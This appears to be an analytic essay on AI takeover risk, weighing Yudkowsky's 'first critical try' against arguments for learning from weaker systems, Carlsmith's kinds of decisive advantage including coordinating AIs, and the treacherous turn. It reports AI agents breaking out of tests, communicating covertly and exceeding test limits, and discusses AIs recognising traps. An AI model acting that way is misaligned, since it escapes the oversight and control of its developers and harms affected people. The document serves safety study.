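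Frequent changes in which developer is ahead suggest that leads are small, as do rivals matching a new ability within weeks. If one developer stayed ahead for a year and its margin on private tests kept growing, that would be evidence that it was pulling away from the others. Another sign would be a company that stopped selling its best models while spending more and more on computers, since it would be giving up revenue to keep an advantage. The best evidence would come from an evaluator with access to several companies' internal models. The evaluator could give each new model the same private test and publish when each company first reached a given score.

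## Whether a smaller gap gives more than one chance

If the leading developers stay only weeks or months apart, the first AI to turn against people will probably face other AIs nearly as capable as itself. People might then survive the attempt and do better next time, in which case Bostrom's claim that humanity gets one chance would be too strong. But that claim often combines the idea that a failure would be irreversible with the separate idea that people can't learn enough from earlier, weaker systems to prevent one.

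A decisive strategic advantage directly implies only that a failure would be irreversible, since an AI that had taken over the world could stop anyone from correcting it. It doesn't determine how much people can learn beforehand. A skydiver whose parachutes fail can't try again, but few skydivers die, because manufacturers have learned a lot from tests with dummies. An irreversible failure becomes likely when the tests differ too much from real use.

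### The first critical try

Yudkowsky made the single chance a main point of *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on why he expected AI to kill everyone. He wrote of a "first critical try" at alignment, the task of giving an AI goals that are safe for people. A try is critical when the AI is intelligent enough to kill everyone if its makers have failed to align it. Carlsmith (2024) quotes the passage in full in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*. One example in the passage is an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and use hacked computers to build something smarter than itself.

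In the same passage, Yudkowsky accepts that people can gather information from weaker systems first, but they can't learn from a mistake that kills them. He considers the problem solvable in principle. If people could go back four years after every such mistake, he thinks they would work out within a hundred years, or about 25 attempts, which ideas succeed.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between Before, when an AI could not take over if it tried, and After, when it could. Bensinger (2025), in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the gap with the example of a general who might stage a coup. Giving him only one new soldier a day doesn't make him safe, because his loyalty while he commands fifty soldiers is poor evidence of what he will do once he commands enough to win.

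In *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that experiments on weaker AI teach something but not enough, replying to critics who have often taken him to mean that such experiments are useless. His best example is the Mars Observer, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. NASA had experience with earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew all the relevant physics. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, which no test on Earth had reproduced, and exploded when the engine restarted.

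His other space example is the Viking 1 lander on Mars, whose software engineers could update by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive no further updates. A mistake in an AI's training could likewise damage its willingness to accept corrections.

These examples show that careful people can fail at a project they get to try only once. But people also succeed at such projects, and Carlsmith mentions the moon landing, which engineers achieved by practising in conditions that were less dangerous but similar enough to teach them what they needed. Whether AI is more like the moon landing or the Mars Observer depends on how closely practice can match the real conditions.

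A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay added that a war is a single try for both sides, and one of them often wins. An AI's first takeover attempt would be a single try for that AI too. But if it failed, people might later build another AI that tried again, whereas people who lost to an AI would have no later attempt.

### One AI or several together

Carlsmith asks who would have to cooperate for a takeover to succeed. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage over humanity.

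| Kind of advantage | When AIs have it | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs could take over together and are able to coordinate | Depend less on AIs to restrain each other, and block secret communication |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if several AIs sought power at about the same time, even without coordinating | Blocking communication would not be enough |
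| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a longer period | Notice and stop each AI before the next one acts |

If one AI has a unilateral advantage, the outcome depends on that AI's choice. This is the scenario Bostrom describes, and Carlsmith thinks people can and should try to prevent it. A small gap between rival AIs helps, because the leading AI would have to defeat the other AIs as well as the rest of the world.

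With a coordination advantage, every AI whose help is necessary must join in. Suppose a takeover needs five AIs and each has a 20 per cent chance of being willing. If those chances are independent, all five will be willing in about one case in 3,000. If the five come from the same training process and share its flaws, the chance could be close to 20 per cent. Having several AIs therefore protects people only to the extent that the AIs fail for different reasons.

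Carlsmith also sees a danger in relying on rival AIs. Defending against a superintelligent hacker might require a superintelligent defender, and supervising an AI that people can't understand might require another such AI. The AIs that prevent any one of them from taking over could then have the power to take over together. In that case, there would still be a first critical try, but it would test the whole group.

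He notes that this doesn't strictly follow. The guards might have no way to communicate unobserved, and people could rely partly on tools that aren't agents or on technology whose safety they can check. Still, he thinks that if AI development doesn't slow down, some group of AIs will probably have a coordination advantage. During OpenAI's security test in July 2026, agents found a way to communicate, which suggests that blocking communication will be difficult.

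Carlsmith's categories also depend on what counts as one AI. He tends to treat copies as a single agent if they share a history and work towards the same outcome in the world. A copy clan would therefore have a unilateral advantage, while the same number of copies would have to coordinate if each cared about its own task.

People may be unable to tell when a critical try is happening, because an AI's chance of a successful takeover could rise gradually from one model to the next, with no clear moment at which it gains a decisive advantage. That could help people. If competition pushes an AI to act while its chance is still 5 per cent, it will probably fail, and its makers will learn about its goals with much less harm done.

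### The case for learning by trial

Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he complains that Yudkowsky often confuses this requirement with being unable to learn from earlier failures. He expects researchers to learn a great deal from experiments, for example by studying deception in AIs too weak to do much harm by it.

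Christiano also doubts that developers will have to apply lessons from weak systems directly to vastly stronger ones. They train AI continuously as its intelligence rises, so each system should be only a little more capable than one they have already studied. He also argues that AI should become useful for safety research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. By the time it can double the overall pace of AI research, it should be able to greatly speed up alignment research too.

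The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar case in his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage that Bensinger quotes, MacAskill describes people aligning an AI slightly below human level, then using it to help align a human-level AI, and so on. Carlsmith's later essays, including *Giving AIs safe motivations*, also emphasise automated alignment research.

Such a chain contains many critical tries if it continues after AIs can take over. If each of ten successive AIs has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 40 per cent. But if each well-aligned AI helps to halve the risk from the next, the total stays below 10 per cent however long the chain is. MacAskill's proposal therefore depends on safety improving at every step.

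Whether a smaller gap gives more than one chance also depends on how quickly developers can apply what they learn. MacAskill's best guess is that fully automated AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year. Suppose developers need six months to understand a failure and fix its cause. At the rate METR measured in 2026, time horizons roughly triple in that time. If progress were four times as fast, they would grow about a hundredfold, and developers would be applying the fix to a very different system. If AI sped up safety work by the same factor, the fix would take about six weeks, and time horizons would again only roughly triple.

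Bensinger doubts that AI will speed up safety work this much. He suspects that an AI too weak to notice its own bad goals will also be too weak to do the research properly. But AI ability has turned out to be less uniform than this implies. AI systems in 2026 were far better at proving theorems than at judging research proposals. They could probably help with parts of alignment research that have checkable answers, but people would still have to judge which problems matter.

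Christiano concedes several points that weaken the case for learning by trial and error. He expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it. He also sees a good chance that a catastrophe would be an abrupt coup with little opportunity for resistance. He may also have become less confident of gradual progress. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano now gives the slow takeoff he once thought likely only a 40 per cent chance.

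Close competition can also leave too little time to learn from failures, because a company that pauses to study one may lose its lead unless its rivals pause too.

These critics mostly don't claim that gradual progress would make AI safe. MacAskill has put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 to 10 per cent and supports having the option to slow development. Clara Collier's 2025 review in Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, traces the basic argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to internet writing from 2005 to 2008. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she says she would accept the claim that there is an "unacceptably high chance" of extinction. She objects that Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show that current methods are bound to fail, but showed only that they might.

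### The condition that a safe test leaves out

Yudkowsky argues against the case for gradual trials that lending someone ten dollars can't show whether they would steal a billion. The person's honesty may be the same both times, but only the larger sum is worth stealing. Likewise, a safe test can't give an AI a real chance to take over, so passing it doesn't rule out Bostrom's treacherous turn.

More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem. If an AI behaves well in 300 independent tests, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than 1 per cent of the time in similar conditions. But if the AI would misbehave only when it could win, and it can't win in any of the tests, even 300,000 of them wouldn't show what it would do when it could.

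Gradual progress reduces every other difference between the last AI that couldn't take over and the first one that could, so the two might have almost the same training and abilities. Bensinger thinks the step would probably change the AI itself as well as its opportunities, and that some of the developers' theories would turn out to be wrong. But a smaller step should create fewer new problems, so a slow takeoff would improve the odds even if one decisive difference remained.

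Researchers can partly reproduce that difference by making an AI believe it has a chance to escape. This is the best substitute for a real opportunity, but more capable AIs should be harder to fool. An AI far above human ability might recognise every trap people could set, which is another reason the size of its lead over humans affects how much researchers can learn.

The objection also depends on a badly trained AI waiting until it has power. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that the AI might instead cheat on its tasks or pursue its goals clumsily, which developers would see early. The treacherous AI that waits is the most dangerous case, but nobody knows what share of alignment failures would be like that.

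### What developers learned from the failures of 2026

OpenAI called the July 2026 break-in by its agents a "warning shot". People found out, stopped the agents and changed how they trained AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of such incidents. This is good evidence that serious failures can be visible and survivable, but the break-in was not a critical try, because nothing suggests that the agents could have taken over the world.

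Other failures took longer to notice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them after searching about 141,000 records. That search missed some records, and the company did not discover the fourth case until August, though it had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. At the pace METR measured, time horizons would have grown nearly fourfold between January and August, and developers can't learn from a failure in time if they discover it two or three generations later.

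It was also unclear what the failures meant. In those four cases, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the error rather than as evidence of bad goals, and later retreated from that statement. Better network controls would be enough if the error was the whole cause, but if the models were also too willing to break rules, such controls would hide the problem until a model found a way around them.

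In a later case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet for a test, so a configuration error can't explain what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Failures this frequent are easy to study, but a failure that occurred once in a million runs, or only when success was certain, would be much harder to find.

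The absence of a catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence. The August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely in Anthropic's models, partly because of the company's experience with earlier ones. It listed as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grew.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report, so it can't establish that the models had bad goals either.

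An AI too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one whether its goals are good or bad, so people can learn very little from its record about a stronger successor. Any safety that comes only from an AI's limited ability also disappears as that ability grows.

### What would show that lessons carry over

Cotra writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training has taught a model to pass them. Researchers could get better evidence by testing whether a lesson from one generation of AI holds for the next.

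Researchers could develop a safety method on one model, write down how often they expect it to fail on a much stronger one, and then apply it unchanged. A correct prediction would be most impressive if the stronger model had gained an ability that might defeat the method, such as recognising tests or hiding its reasoning. Several correct predictions in a row would give some reason to trust the next, as long as the next increase in ability was no larger than the earlier ones.

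A harder test would use models that one team had trained to secretly seek power. A second team, not told which models these were, would look for them using methods developed on weaker AI. If it found 95 per cent of them in one generation, 70 per cent in the next and 40 per cent in the one after, the lessons from weaker AI would not be carrying over to stronger AI. A steady 95 per cent would be encouraging, although goals that arise by accident might be harder to find than goals that researchers trained in.

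Researchers could also offer an AI increasingly valuable opportunities to misbehave, from stealing a few dollars to copying itself onto computers outside the company's control. Good behaviour at every level would be better evidence than any number of tests in which the AI had nothing to gain, but only if the AI believed the opportunities were real. Researchers would need a way to check this from its internal workings, because an AI that had recognised the trap would have reason to lie about it.

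The failures of 2026 provide a more immediate test. Developers changed their training and security after the break-ins. If their next, more capable models stop breaking rules even in situations the developers did not train them for, and not just in tests that resemble the original incidents, the lesson will have carried over at least once.
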